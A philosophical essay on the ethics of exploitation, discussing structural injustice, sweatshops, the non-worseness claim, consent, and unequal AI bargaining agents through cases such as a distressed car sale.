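Zwolinski (2011) argues in *Structural Exploitation* that background injustice should play "fairly little" part in our understanding of exploitation. In his example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a hiker is stranded in the desert because she planned badly, and a man offers to rescue her in exchange for everything she owns. He seems to exploit her even though nobody wronged her before he arrived, and Zwolinski thinks this is because the terms are unfair.

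A defender of Steiner could answer that justice requires us to rescue people from mortal danger when we easily can. On this view, the man is threatening to withhold something he owes the hiker, which many philosophers would call coercion. That seems right about her case, but the answer gives up much of Steiner's test, because the injustice is now the demand itself rather than an earlier event that weakened her position. The answer also doesn't apply to the woman who lost her rent money betting on a horse, since nobody has a duty to buy her car.

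An earlier injustice doesn't seem necessary for exploitation. The alternative is to accept that the rescuer does not exploit the hiker because she is responsible for being stranded. But the hiker, like the woman who jumped into the sea, can be responsible for her trouble without owing her rescuer everything she has.

Zwolinski also denies that an earlier injustice is enough to make a later transaction exploitative. If an arsonist burns down a woman's house and a contractor rebuilds it at the normal market price, the contractor profits from a crime against her but doesn't exploit her.

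This shows that people can profit from an injustice without exploiting its victim. It less clearly refutes Steiner, because the contractor charges her no more than he would charge anyone else for the same work. A harder case for Steiner would be a town where arsonists burn down forty houses, and the demand for builders raises the price of a new house from $300,000 to $390,000. The same week, a faulty toaster burns down another woman's house. If the contractor's own costs haven't changed, he gains $90,000 more from her than he would have without the arsonists, and she gains $90,000 less. By Steiner's test he exploits her. But builders are scarce, and he charges her what everyone else is paying, so her complaint seems to be against the arsonists.

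The case would be different if the contractor had paid the arsonists. Wenner and Gray (2026), in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, use the term "stage setting" for committing or using injustice to shape the background conditions of a deal and so strengthen one's bargaining position. One of their examples is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which drug companies pushed for. Many poorer countries used to limit patents on medicines. The agreement required strong patents, and many essential medicines became more expensive. Since access to healthcare is one of the main reasons people in these countries volunteer for drug trials, the companies that run the trials can now recruit them for less.

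Wenner and Gray argue that a company can't then defend its terms by pointing out that the volunteers are better off than they would be without the trial, because the company helped to decide how well off they would be without it. They contrast such companies with a tow-truck driver who happens to find someone in trouble. The argument is convincing against a company that lobbied for the agreement, even if the company had nothing to do with the original causes of the volunteers' poverty, but it is weaker against one that runs trials and never lobbied.

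### What "structural" means

Philosophers mean several things by structural exploitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Zwolinski calls exploitation structural when it results from unjust conditions in the background of an exchange. In this sense, one person still exploits another through a deal.

On McKeown's account in *Global Structural Exploitation*, structural exploitation forces groups with low social standing to give up their productive powers for the benefit of groups with higher standing. Productive powers include the ability to work and to develop as an autonomous person. Her main example is the migration of millions of women from poor countries to rich ones to work as nannies and maids. Knowing whether each household pays its nanny fairly wouldn't explain why these women are the ones who do this work. McKeown admits that productive powers are harder to measure than Marx's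 surplus labour. She also suspects that exploitation has no single core, and that different wrongs may be involved in markets, intimate relationships and whole economies.

The philosopher Gabriel Wollner, as the encyclopedia quotes him, holds that structures exploit when someone's position in them means that she has to take unfair advantage of others to maximise her revenue. A nanny agency might be in this position if any agency that paid its nannies more would lose its customers to cheaper rivals. Wollner (2019), in *Anonymous exploitation*, also argues that the exploiter can be a group agent, or a group that isn't an agent at all. A firm is presumably a group agent, while rich families who employ nannies might be a group that isn't an agent, since they benefit as a group without ever acting together.

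On some Marxist accounts, a person is exploited if she works more hours than it took to produce the goods she consumes, even if we can't say who exploits her. For example, someone who works 40 hours a week and consumes goods that took 25 hours to make counts as exploited.

The claim that immigration rules and poverty at home make women easy to exploit as nannies is different from the claim that the labour market exploits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds the second claim less plausible because an exploiter has to benefit, and a system that puts one group at another's mercy doesn't itself benefit, though the families and agencies do. If the system only makes nannies exploitable, a family can avoid exploiting its own nanny by paying her properly. But if the exploitation consists in the pattern as a whole, the family is still part of it, however well it pays.

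### Unequal bargaining agents

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, discuss the differences in power and outcomes that may arise when people differ in their access to AI agents, or in the quality or number of agents they have. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the side with the weaker agent predictably loses out, though experiments are needed to measure how much.

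Not every such difference is unjust. Sharp and colleagues note that some people will choose not to use agents at all, and a seller who haggles for herself because she enjoys it can't complain that the buyer's software is better. On Steiner's view, a seller who can't afford a good agent can't complain of injustice either, unless her poverty or the agent's price results from a violation of someone's rights.

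Roemer's test is more demanding. People can't transfer a talent for bargaining, so it belongs with the skills that only the socialist version of his test distributes equally. An AI agent is property or a paid service, which a society could distribute equally. But if people with weak agents withdrew with their share of the good ones, they would also lose the chance to trade with everyone else, including most of the people with money to buy cars. It may be better to ask whether they would gain from having equal agents if nothing else changed. They probably would, but this shows only that the inequality leaves them worse off, and we would still need a reason to think they are entitled to equality.

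Dividing society into two groups is also awkward here. In *Manifold exploitations*, Folbre (2020) defines exploitation by the economic advantages people gain from unfair bargaining power. She observes that the same people often occupy contradictory positions. A woman whose agent is outmatched when she sells her car might hire a cleaner the same week through an app whose agent drives down the cleaner's pay.

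The case for calling an unequal starting point unjust is stronger when someone deliberately prevents the other side from using good agents. Sharp and colleagues point out that platforms and other companies that control data and software can decide how useful an agent is. Suppose the main website for used cars lets dealers' agents search all its past sales but blocks private sellers' agents from doing so, because dealers lobbied for this rule. Two equally well-equipped agents would agree on $7,500 for a car, but under this rule dealers buy it for $7,100.

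A dealer who lobbied for the rule and pays $7,100 helped create the conditions for his own bargain, and it seems right to say that he exploits the seller. A dealer who pays $7,100 without having lobbied exploits her by Steiner's test, provided the rule is unjust. His case differs from that of the contractor who charged the going rate after the fires, because the contractor's price reflected a real shortage of builders, while the $400 discount exists only because the website has weakened the sellers. A dealer who pays $7,500 is more like the contractor who rebuilt the arson victim's house at the normal price. He has a better agent than the seller, but he doesn't use it to take more from her.

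Competition may make it hard for him to keep paying $7,500. If other dealers buy for $7,100 and pass some of the saving on to customers, he will lose business, which puts him in the position Wollner describes. A rule that gave sellers' agents the same access would help both him and the sellers.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two broader proposals: a basic agent for everyone, and a system of credentials that would let people's agents deal only with agents of similar ability. A basic agent might help a seller with no haggling experience more than it helps a dealer who buys cars every day, even if the dealer's own agent is still better. Matching agents by ability would protect her from being outmatched, but it would also leave her with fewer potential buyers. If her rent were due on Friday and the only buyer who could pay in time had a better agent, she would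 be unable to sell the car to that buyer.

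## Consent, mutual benefit and the sweatshop debate

A rule that kept the car seller away from her only buyer would protect her from his better agent, but it would also cost her the $500 she gains by selling for $4,500 instead of keeping the car. She agreed to the sale and prefers it to no sale. Most people think the buyer would have wronged no one by not buying the car, so it is hard to see how buying it, which suits her better, can wrong her.

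### The argument for the buyer

We can state the puzzle as an argument with three premises:

1. The buyer may refuse to deal with her.
2. The deal benefits both of them, both consent to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. An act that is worse for no one than a permitted act is not wrong.

The buyer therefore does nothing wrong by paying $4,500. The same reasoning would clear someone who sells generators at triple the price after a hurricane, since we don't blame people who stay at home instead. Defenders of sweatshops also rely on this reasoning, as Barnes (2013) notes in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*. The economist Joan Robinson remarked that being exploited by capitalists is far less miserable than not being exploited at all.

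The third premise goes further than the non-worseness claim, which is only that such a deal can't be worse than no deal. Ferguson points out that two acts can both be wrong even if one is better than the other. So someone could accept the non-worseness claim and still condemn the buyer, as long as they also condemned people who refuse to deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the similar point that if charging high prices in a disaster is no worse than staying at home, perhaps the people who stay at home deserve more blame than we thought.

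According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim. Some of them question whether real deals satisfy the second premise. Erik Malmqvist argues that deals that suit both sides often harm third parties, as when a worker who accepts a fourteen-hour day makes it harder for others to insist on ten. This is an important objection in practice, but it doesn't help the car seller, whose sale affects nobody else. Her defenders have to reject the first premise or the third. (Ferguson's more recent view, that valid consent stops many standard cases of exploitation from being wrong, is a separate argument.)

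### Is the stronger party free to refuse?

In *The Exploitation Problem*, Horton (2019) looks for a way to avoid the conclusion that, if exploiting people is wrong, we should leave them to suffer instead. Muñoz sets out Horton's main example in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. A stranger called Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You could give him the money, keep it, or hand it over on condition that he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, with no breaks. Bob would eagerly accept the job, which pays about 63 cents an hour.

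Horton's solution is that it is wrong to keep the money. Bob's labour is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could offer him a kinder deal and still break even. Suppose, for illustration, that his 1,600 hours are worth $8,000 to you. Then 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days, would repay you for saving his sight. Horton holds that it is wrong to let someone suffer a significant harm when you could prevent it without loss to yourself or others and without breaking any other moral rule. On this view, exploiting Bob and ignoring him are both wrong, but if you are going to do one or the other, you ought to exploit him.

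This seems to imply that firms act wrongly if they never open factories in poor countries, but the requirement may be weaker than it looks. A firm that could break even in Nicaragua might make a large profit by building the same factory at home. If we count that lost profit as a cost of building in Nicaragua, Horton's principle permits the firm to stay at home.

Muñoz objects that the solution works only when the stronger party can break even. Suppose the law lets you only keep the $1,000, give it away, or exploit Bob. Giving it away is costly, so you needn't do it, and the original puzzle returns. Muñoz thinks real cases can be like this. Many foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the country if they quit and can't find a new employer within two weeks. It is far from obvious that the government could find a fairer policy that would cost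 it nothing. Horton could reply that exploitation isn't wrong when no break-even deal is available. But Bob's 1,600 hours look like exploitation whether or not the law would have allowed a shorter contract.

Horton's principle has an odd effect on the car sale. If the seller would be evicted for missing the rent, the buyer isn't permitted to walk away, because he could pay up to $7,800 without losing anything. Whether he must pay more than $4,500 depends on whether that price would leave her significantly harmed, as it would if she needs a car for work and can't replace this one. If she would only have less money in the bank, paying $4,500 may be all that the principle requires.

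### Saving one person when you could save two

Horton has also written about a different puzzle, in which a building is about to collapse on two children. You could hold open a small gap that lets one of them escape, which would crush both your arms. You could instead hold open a larger gap that lets both escape, with exactly the same injury to you. You don't have to sacrifice your arms, but if you do, it seems wrong to save only one child. Saving one is then wrong even though it is no worse than saving nobody, which is permitted.

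This doesn't quite refute the third premise as I worded it above, because saving one child is worse for the rescuer than saving none.

A clean counterexample to the third premise would involve someone who loses nothing by helping but is still free to refuse. Muñoz suggests that people are free to refuse to donate bone marrow even if they would be fully compensated. Suppose a compensated donor's marrow could treat two patients with no more burden to him than treating one, but he donates on condition that only one of them gets it. His donation is no worse for anyone than a refusal, and he was free to refuse, but it still seems wrong of him to impose the condition, so the third premise looks false.

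It doesn't follow that exploitation is wrong. The donor gains nothing from his condition, while the car buyer saves $3,100 by paying $4,500 instead of the market price. Horton calls the likeness between his two puzzles superficial and solves them separately, but Muñoz thinks one answer covers both. On Muñoz's view, whether an act is permissible depends on both the moral reasons for it and our prerogatives, which are permissions to avoid sacrifices. Muñoz therefore rejects the common picture of acts on a single scale from worst to best, where any act at least as good as a permissible one must be permissible too. A prerogative can justify an act without making it any better. For example, you have a prerogative to keep your arms, but none to save one child rather than two, since you would lose your arms in either rescue.

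Unlike this rescuer, the car buyer can appeal to cost, because he saves $3,100 by paying $4,500 instead of $7,600. To condemn him, we have to add that a prerogative to keep one's money doesn't include a prerogative to profit from someone else's trouble. Many people believe this, but a defender of the buyer will say that this is the point in dispute.

Wertheimer argues that some duties arise only when people choose to deal with each other. A man may stay single, but if he marries, he must treat his wife fairly. Zwolinski and the economist Benjamin Powell can accept this about marriage but deny that employment creates a similar duty. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, tries to answer them using only facts about employment.

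Kates compares two ways of making a cake. In the first, a man bakes it alone and offers a neighbour a slice. She can't complain that the slice is small, because the cake is his. In the second, he has the oven and ingredients but can't bake, so he asks her to do it. He was free to ask someone else, but now the cake belongs to both of them, and he can't decide her share by himself. Kates thinks defenders of sweatshops treat wages like the slice in the first case when they say firms "help" workers. But owners and workers produce the gains together. An owner may say there would be no gains if he hadn't hired a worker, but she can say the same about her decision to work for him.

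This is a good reply to the idea that a wage is a kind of gift, but it doesn't establish how large the worker's share should be. A defender of the market wage can agree that she has a claim to a share and say that the market wage is that share. Nor does the fact that each side makes the other's gain possible show that they should split the gains equally. The man with the spare water and the thirsty hiker also make each other's gain possible, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is entitled to half the value of her life.

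### Ferguson's solution to the paradox

Ferguson presents the puzzle as a conflict between four claims, each of which is plausible by itself:

- Unfair deals are wrong.
- A deal that benefits both sides, and to which both consent, is better than no deal.
- Permissible acts are better than wrong ones.
- People don't ordinarily have to make a deal just because both sides would gain.

In his example, Alice would sell an apple for anything above $1, and Bob would pay up to $2.50. The fair price is $1.50, but Alice asks for $2. Selling at $2 is unfair, so it is wrong. By the second claim, not trading is worse than trading at $2. By the third claim, an act that is worse than a wrong act is also wrong, so it is wrong not to trade, even though Bob may surely decline to buy the apple.

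Ferguson solves this by weakening the second claim. He says that where beneficial deals are possible, at least one must be better than no deal, but the others need not be. This lets him rank the sale at $1.50 first, no sale second and the sale at $2 last. An unfair deal can be worse than no deal because the exploiter could have offered a fair one and didn't.

The solution requires that a fair and beneficial deal always be available. Ferguson argues that it is, because a fair price divides the gains from the deal and so must lie between the two reservation prices. For the traveller whose only buyer will pay at most $200 for her phone, the fair price would then be somewhere between $100 and $200, even if the phone would fetch $1,000 elsewhere. (He sets aside cases where one side already owes the other something, as when a thief offers to sell back a stolen car.)

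A drawback of this solution is that it ranks the sale of the car at $4,500 below no sale, although the seller and the buyer both prefer the sale. Ferguson accepts this because he wants to keep the third claim. He argues that if a wrong act could be better than a permissible one, morality would forbid us to bring about more of what it is meant to protect. Muñoz would answer that the buyer's prerogatives can make walking away permissible even if it is not better than the sale.

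The table below applies the main positions to the car sale. Horton's row is based on the assumption that both eviction and the low price would do the seller significant harm.

| Position | May he walk away? | May he pay $4,500? | If he will do one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the argument | Yes | Yes | Buying is no worse |
| Horton | No | No | He ought to buy |
| Ferguson | Yes | No | Walking away is better |
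| Muñoz | Yes | No | Buying is no worse |

Suppose the buyer has decided to pay no more than $4,500 and asks a friend whether he should buy the car at all. On Ferguson's ranking, the friend should tell him not to, and the seller would be evicted for the sake of fairness to her. That seems wrong, which is a reason to prefer Muñoz's view or Horton's. The friend's advice to buy wouldn't excuse the buyer for paying so little, since he could still pay more.

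The remaining option is to accept that the buyer does nothing wrong, perhaps adding that he is mean or that a better person would have paid more. But the same argument implies that a man who rescues a stranded hiker in exchange for everything she owns does nothing wrong either, and even Zwolinski, who defends sweatshops, thinks that this man wrongfully exploits her.

### What workers' choices show

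Philosophers have tested these arguments mostly on sweatshops, which are workplaces with low wages, long hours and unsafe conditions, often in poor countries. Robert Ross described one, the Chentex garment factory in Nicaragua, in a 2004 book. Its workers earned 30 to 40 cents an hour, less than 1% of the retail price of the jeans they sewed. One former worker lived with her husband and baby in a ten-foot-square shack with a dirt floor. But garment workers could earn two or three times Nicaragua's income per person of about $470 a year, and people competed for the jobs.

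Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, argues that outsiders should respect workers' decisions to take sweatshop jobs, partly because those decisions show what the workers prefer. If a woman chooses a factory job over her other options, taking that job away will probably harm her, even if her options are unjustly few. Zwolinski imagines a kidnapper who asks his captive which of two meals she would like and then gives her the other one. The kidnapper wrongs her again by ignoring her choice, even though it was far from free.

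The other reason is autonomy. People take these jobs to survive or to send their children to school, and choices so central to their lives deserve respect even if an outsider could choose better for them. Zwolinski compares this with religion, where we may try to persuade a neighbour to give up his faith but may not force him to. Similarly, activists may try to persuade workers to turn down sweatshop jobs, or open a better factory and compete for their labour, but they may not ban the jobs. Zwolinski is also suspicious of laws that would put workers out of these jobs by making them too expensive to employ.

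Zwolinski's argument concerns what third parties may do. He doesn't claim that a worker's choice makes her treatment permissible, so one could accept his whole argument and still think that the factory owner wrongs her.

A worker's choice to take a sweatshop job shows that she prefers it to having no job at the factory. It doesn't show that she prefers it to the same job at a higher wage, so a minimum wage harms her only if it makes her lose the job. *In Defense of Sweatshops* gives the usual economic argument that it will. If a worker brings in $2.50 an hour after other costs, a firm that paid her $2.51 would lose a cent for every hour she worked, and would lay her off. This means that the firm won't pay her more than $2.50, but not that it already pays her that much. If she earns $1.80, a law that required $2.30 would still leave the firm a gain of 20 cents an hour.

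The philosophers Chris Meyers and Jeremy Snyder argue that multinationals should pay a living wage because their workers are in extreme need, the firms depend on those workers, and the firms can afford it. The Chentex figures give some support to the claim that they can afford it. If a pair of jeans sells for $30, the workers earn less than 30 cents for sewing it, so doubling their pay would add less than 30 cents to the cost. But Chentex was a subcontractor. If it made a profit of only 10 cents on each pair, it couldn't have doubled wages unless the retailers had paid it more. Whether a living wage is affordable may therefore depend on which firm in the supply chain has to pay for it.

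Besides low pay, Denis Arnold and Norman Bowie object that sweatshops break labour laws, expose workers to danger, and abuse and coerce them. Zwolinski's argument has less force against these charges, because a woman who accepts 35 cents an hour hasn't agreed to let her supervisor threaten her, or to work overtime that her employer never mentioned. If workers know about such treatment in advance and still take the job, that shows only that they expect to be better off despite it. Similarly, the captive in Zwolinski's example would rather have her favourite meal than the other one, but that doesn't excuse the kidnapping.

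Workers can also be mistaken about how a job will turn out, especially if they have never worked in a factory. To test whether their choices are good evidence that the jobs are better than the alternatives, researchers could offer jobs by lottery to some applicants and compare their later income and health with those of the applicants who missed out. Comparing factory workers with their neighbours would be less informative, because people who apply may differ from those who don't. Even a favourable result would show only that the jobs are better than the alternatives, which critics such as Arnold and Bowie needn't deny.

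There is also a collective action argument for labour standards, which Kates has defended. Suppose every worker would rather that all of them worked ten hours a day than that all of them worked fourteen, but employers give the jobs to whoever will work longest. We can put invented numbers on how good each outcome is for a worker:

| | Others insist on ten hours | Others accept fourteen |
|---|---|---|
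| She insists on ten hours | 10 | 2 |
| She accepts fourteen | 12 | 7 |

Whatever the others do, she does better by accepting fourteen hours. The same is true of everyone else, so they all end up with 7 when they could all have had 10. Each freely chose the longer day, but they would all vote for a law against it. This is a good answer to Zwolinski, because a law that the workers want hardly disregards their preferences. But it works only if the factory stays open and keeps hiring as many people under the law. If the factory closes, they may all end up with 2. People who can't get factory jobs might also prefer to keep the right to offer longer hours.

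### When a ban helps the weaker party

Even if the car buyer acts wrongly, that doesn't settle whether the law should stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the view that only harm or a violation of rights can justify state interference. On that view, it would make little sense to forbid a man to sell water to disaster victims for $12 a bottle when the state can't make him sell it at all. But a ban on that price can lead him to offer his customers a better deal.

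This works best against a monopolist, someone who faces no competition, if he would still deal at a fairer price. Suppose the law forbids anyone to buy a car like hers for less than $7,000. The buyer can no longer hold out for $4,500, but he would pay up to $7,800, so he pays $7,000 and she gains an extra $2,500. If he would have paid no more than $6,500, the law stops the sale and she loses the $500 she would have gained.

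Lawmakers can't see what each buyer would pay, so they have to consider buyers in general. At $7,000 she is $3,000 better off than with no sale, and at $4,500 she is $500 better off. The law helps sellers like her on average if more than one buyer in six would still buy at the higher price. Even then, it could do serious harm, since the sellers who lose their only buyer may be the ones with the most urgent need.

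In a highly competitive market, a ban is more likely to leave the weaker party worse off. If garment workers bring in $2.50 an hour and competition has already pushed their wages up to $2.40, the remaining 10 cents may be just enough to keep the factory open. A minimum wage of $3 would then close it, because the employer has no extra profit that the law could transfer to the workers. The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on how competitive the market for sweatshop labour is, which can differ from one town to the next.

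A ban might also protect people who don't know that better offers exist, such as a worker who accepts a bad job without realising that the factory across the road pays more. The encyclopedia calls this a "soft paternalist" reason. Telling her about the other factory would often be simpler than a ban, and she could keep her current job if the other factory had no vacancies.

Wood warns that interfering with a deal may leave the vulnerable person with "an even worse fate than being exploited". He contrasts interference with redistribution, which gives people resources so that they no longer need to accept bad terms. If someone lends the car seller $1,800 for a few weeks, she no longer has to sell in time to pay the rent, and she will again accept no less than $7,400. She can sell the car for about $7,600, repay the loan and keep $5,800, compared with the $2,700 she has left after selling for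 $4,500 and paying the rent. The loan doesn't require anyone to work out a fair price or find out what the buyer would pay, and if he walks away, she can wait for another buyer. A safety net would similarly help sweatshop workers refuse bad terms, though it would cost far more, and the governments of poor countries may be unable to pay for it.

Consumers can also redistribute money to workers. Ferguson and Ostmann, in *Sweatshops and Consumer Choices*, compare clothes from a sweatshop with identical clothes from a rich country. They argue that buying the sweatshop clothes and paying the workers the difference between their wage and a fair one is morally better than buying the other clothes. A boycott may leave the workers without jobs. But it is hard to get the money to the people who sewed a particular shirt, and to stop their employer from cutting wages once he learns that customers are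 topping them up.

The law could also let the deal go ahead and make the stronger party pay afterwards. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* argues that a victim still has a claim to redress even if she consented to the deal and benefited from it. Cancelling the car sale would do little for the seller, because she would have to return the $4,500 and has already spent $1,800 of it on rent. An order that the buyer pay her another $3,100 would help her much more. But if buyers come to expect such orders, those unwilling to pay a total of $7,600 will stay away, just as they would under a ban.

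## Whether exploitation is a distinct wrong

An order to pay the car seller another $3,100 would bring her up to the market price. If she then had nothing left to complain about, "exploitation" might just be another name for dealing at an unfair price. Similarly, we have a phrase for bicycle theft and good reason to warn people about it, but a bicycle thief commits no wrong beyond theft.

Philosophers have tried to reduce exploitation to harm, to unfair gain, or to dealing with someone without her valid consent. But exploitation may not be a single kind of wrong. *The facets of exploitation* distinguishes four common uses of the word: unfair advantage, unequal exchange, using people as means, and free-riding. Someone who dodges train fares makes no deal with the passengers who pay, so whatever is wrong with free-riding may have little to do with whatever is wrong with the car sale.

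In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, Valdman denies that rules against harming, coercing or using people, or a duty to rescue them, can fully explain why exploitation is wrong. But his own account appeals to excessive benefits, so unfair gain might still explain the wrong.

### Harm

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exploitation is harmful when it leaves the victim both worse off than she was before and worse off than she was entitled to be. If the car seller was entitled to a fair price, she meets only the second condition. Someone who reduces exploitation to harm can say that the second condition is enough, and that the buyer harmed her by $3,100.

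But suppose the buyer walks away. The car is worth $4,000 to the seller under the deadline, so without a sale she is $3,600 worse off than she would be after a fair sale. If any shortfall from a fair deal were a harm, walking away would harm her more than buying at $4,500. We could avoid this conclusion by saying that only someone who buys the car owes her a fair price. That may be right, but it is a rule about how to treat the people we deal with, and harm then explains little of why the low price is wrong.

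The harm account must also say that the exploiter gains, since a careless driver who does $3,100 of damage to her car doesn't exploit her. This makes it hard to distinguish from the view that exploitation is unfair gain.

### Unfair gain and nothing more

Ferguson lists Arneson among the many philosophers who treat wrongful exploitation as nothing more than unfair dealing. This view is simple, and it explains why selling a sandwich to a hungry woman at the usual price is innocent. Its critics say it makes nearly every deal exploitative. Vrousalis asks what the word "exploits" adds if it means only "treats unfairly".

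Arneson's side could reply that we save the word "exploitation" for the worst cases, and that perhaps sweatshops are just much more unfair than bus fares. Ferguson doubts this, because sweatshop workers may be no more underpaid than equally poor people in other jobs. People who pick rags for a living are often more vulnerable than sweatshop workers, but he thinks any exploitation of them seems different. Ferguson's objection isn't strong, since someone who buys rags for far less than they are worth may well exploit the people who collect them.

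The violin sold at a yard sale is a better objection. Its buyer gained more than six times as much at the seller's expense as the car buyer did, yet only the car buyer looks like an exploiter. Arneson could say that both gains are unfair but the violin buyer has an excuse, because he didn't know. "Exploitation" would then mean an unfair gain for which someone deserves blame, and it still wouldn't name a further wrong.

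### Ferguson's argument from consent

Ferguson's more recent argument threatens Arneson's view from the other side. He accepts that unfairness counts against a deal, but denies that it is enough to make the deal wrong. His argument has five steps:

1. An unfair deal wrongs the party who gets too little, unless something cancels the wrong.
2. Her valid consent cancels it.
3. So an unfair deal wrongs her only if her consent is invalid.
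4. Unfair terms don't make consent invalid. Fraud, coercion and some kinds of pressure do.
5. Many standard cases of exploitation involve none of these.

It follows that many standard cases of exploitation are not wrong. This argument differs from the non-worseness claim because it depends on the weaker party's right to decide what happens to her labour and property, not on whether the deal is better for her than no deal.

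The argument depends mostly on the second step. Consent plainly cancels some wrongs, as when it turns an assault into a boxing match. Ferguson argues that it can also cancel the wrong of unfairness, on both the will theory and the interest theory of rights. On the will theory, having a right means being able to insist on it or waive it, so a right to a fair price that the seller couldn't waive would make no sense. On the interest theory, rights protect people's interests, and a right to a fair price might seem to protect the seller better if she can't waive it, just as workers can't waive the minimum wage. Ferguson replies that having no deal serves her interests even worse than an unfair deal does. If her interests give her a right not to be paid $4,500, they should also give her a right to have the buyer deal with her, and hardly anyone thinks she has that right.

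This reply is too quick. The buyer has interests too, and a duty to buy the car would burden him more than a duty to pay fairly if he buys it. Being able to waive a right can also hurt the person who holds the right. If the seller can waive her right to $7,600, the buyer can refuse to deal until she does. If she can't, a scrupulous buyer who wants the car has to pay her $7,600. A buyer who would never pay that much will leave, so whether the power to waive helps her depends on which buyers she is likely to meet.

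Ferguson also argues that people who buy cigarettes or lottery tickets usually end up worse off, yet we think their informed consent makes the sale permissible. It would be odd if consent could do this for a deal that harms the buyer but not for one that benefits her. He also describes how he considered selling his old smartwatch, which would have fetched about $75 online, to a neighbour for $20, but eventually gave it to her. If he may sell the watch for a fair price and may also give it away, it seems that he may accept any price in between.

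One could use a distinction of Steiner's to object that selling the watch for $20 would have been a favour, because Ferguson didn't want more from his neighbour. The car seller, by contrast, would gladly have taken more. Ferguson answers that a buyer often can't tell which kind of seller he is dealing with. If only the seller's private wishes separate a favour from an unfair deal, a buyer who pays $20 may wrong one seller and not another without being able to know it.

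But a favour and a hard bargain also differ in what the buyer does. The car buyer's agent got its price by letting the seller believe that the buyer would walk away, as anyone who read the messages could see, whereas the neighbour didn't get the watch cheaply by refusing to pay more. The buyer was entitled to walk away, as Ferguson could reply, but that doesn't settle whether he may use that freedom to get terms that are unfair to the seller.

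The second step has another problem. Suppose the seller says, "I'll take the $4,500, but you should be ashamed of yourself." She has consented to the sale, so the buyer doesn't steal the car, but it is much less clear that she has given up her complaint about the price. People often pay a disputed bill under protest so that they can argue about it later. Ferguson might say that agreeing to a price just is giving up any claim to a better one, but the owner in the watch story wanted his neighbour to have a bargain, whereas the car seller accepted the price because it was the only one she could get.

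### What makes consent invalid

The fourth step seems right about some cases. Ferguson imagines a well-paid academic who takes a badly paid side job to fund her photography. She understands the offer, has time to think and doesn't need the money. The low wage doesn't interfere with her decision, and if she is content with it, she has little to complain about.

Ferguson argues that pressure makes consent invalid when it leads someone to make a mistake, as when a used-car salesman hurries a customer so that she won't notice the terms. The consent of the woman with the rent deadline may be invalid for this reason if she is panicking. But if she has correctly worked out that $4,500 is the best she can get by Friday, the deadline hasn't impaired her judgement. Ferguson points out that people in desperate circumstances are often the most alert to which option is best.

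That leaves coercion, which he thinks is the most promising explanation of why standard cases are wrong. He defines it as getting someone to act by threatening to do something impermissible. A man who finds a woman in a pit must help her, so if he threatens to leave her there unless she pays a fortune, he coerces her. A stranger usually has no duty to buy someone's car, so threatening not to buy it isn't coercive. The same is true of an employer who threatens not to hire someone but has no duty to hire them.

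Blackmail suggests that this definition is too narrow. A man who knows that his neighbour is having an affair may be free to tell her husband or keep quiet. If he demands $3,000 for his silence, her agreement to pay hardly makes it acceptable for him to keep the money. The blackmail seems wrong even if the husband ought to know, so the problem doesn't seem to be that telling him would be wrong. If a threat to do something permissible can make consent invalid, the buyer can't clear himself just by pointing out that he was free to leave.

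Ferguson allows that consent may come in degrees. If someone threatens to flick a woman's ear unless she gives him a bite of her sandwich, her consent to the bite is perhaps partly valid. He prefers to say that consent cancels the wrong of unfairness once it passes some threshold, because he finds it hard to accept that an act could be partly permissible. But a wrong can be more or less serious without being partly permissible. Someone who accepts a low wage when she has other good offers may have a weaker complaint than someone who has none, even if the consent of both passes the threshold.

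Ferguson also concludes that unfairness is secondary, because invalid consent makes unfairness wrong and fraud or coercion usually produces the unfair terms. But a seller who winds back an odometer and then asks only what the car is really worth has lied to the buyer and hardly exploited her. If exploitation requires both unfair terms and invalid consent, neither is obviously primary.

### The use of a weakness

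Many critics of these reductions think that using someone's weakness is itself part of the wrong. Vrousalis, for example, holds that exploiters get one-sided service from people by dominating them. But the usual rescue cases are poor evidence for this. In a 2025 article, Ferguson and Veneziani point out that coercion, unfairness and a lack of voluntary choice could each explain what is wrong in Vrousalis's pit case.

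A cleaner test would keep the terms the same and change only the weakness of the worker's position. Suppose two equally poor women each work 100 hours for a shopkeeper at $20 an hour, when a fair wage would be $30. The first has an offer of $30 from the shop next door, but she is moving away soon and doesn't think changing jobs is worth the trouble. The second has no other offer, and the shopkeeper knows she stays for that reason. He gains $1,000 unfairly from each of them, and each understands her contract. The second woman still seems to have the stronger complaint.

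If that is right, the size of the unfair gain isn't all that matters. But using a weakness may still not be wrong in itself. The first woman could so easily have refused that her consent might do more to cancel the unfairness. This is close to Ferguson's view, if we let consent weaken a complaint by degrees.

The woman with no other offer also has a complaint against the shopkeeper in particular. A charity could make up her lost wages, but he would still have profited from her lack of other work. Arneson can explain part of this, since the shopkeeper still has $1,000 he ought not to have. Arneson has more trouble explaining why she should resent the shopkeeper more than her colleague does, when both lost the same amount to him.

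### What people call exploitation

Ferguson and colleagues' survey about mug sales, reported in *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson 2022), bears on whether people use "exploitation" to mean more than unfair gain. The researchers wrote 31 scenarios and registered the design before the survey began. Everyone first rated the same two simple scenarios, then a random selection of the others. Members of the public rated ten scenarios each, and philosophers could choose to rate ten more.

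The researchers recruited philosophers through academic blogs, a mailing list and emails to about 2,600 addresses. They recruited the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, aiming for 800 people mostly in Britain and another 800 in the United States. In all, they collected over 23,000 ratings.

Unequal gains and power had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if inequality alone added 20 points to a rating and power alone added 15, a sale with both might score 50 points higher instead of 35. Philosophers gave slightly more weight to power, while the public gave slightly more to unequal outcomes and disrespect.

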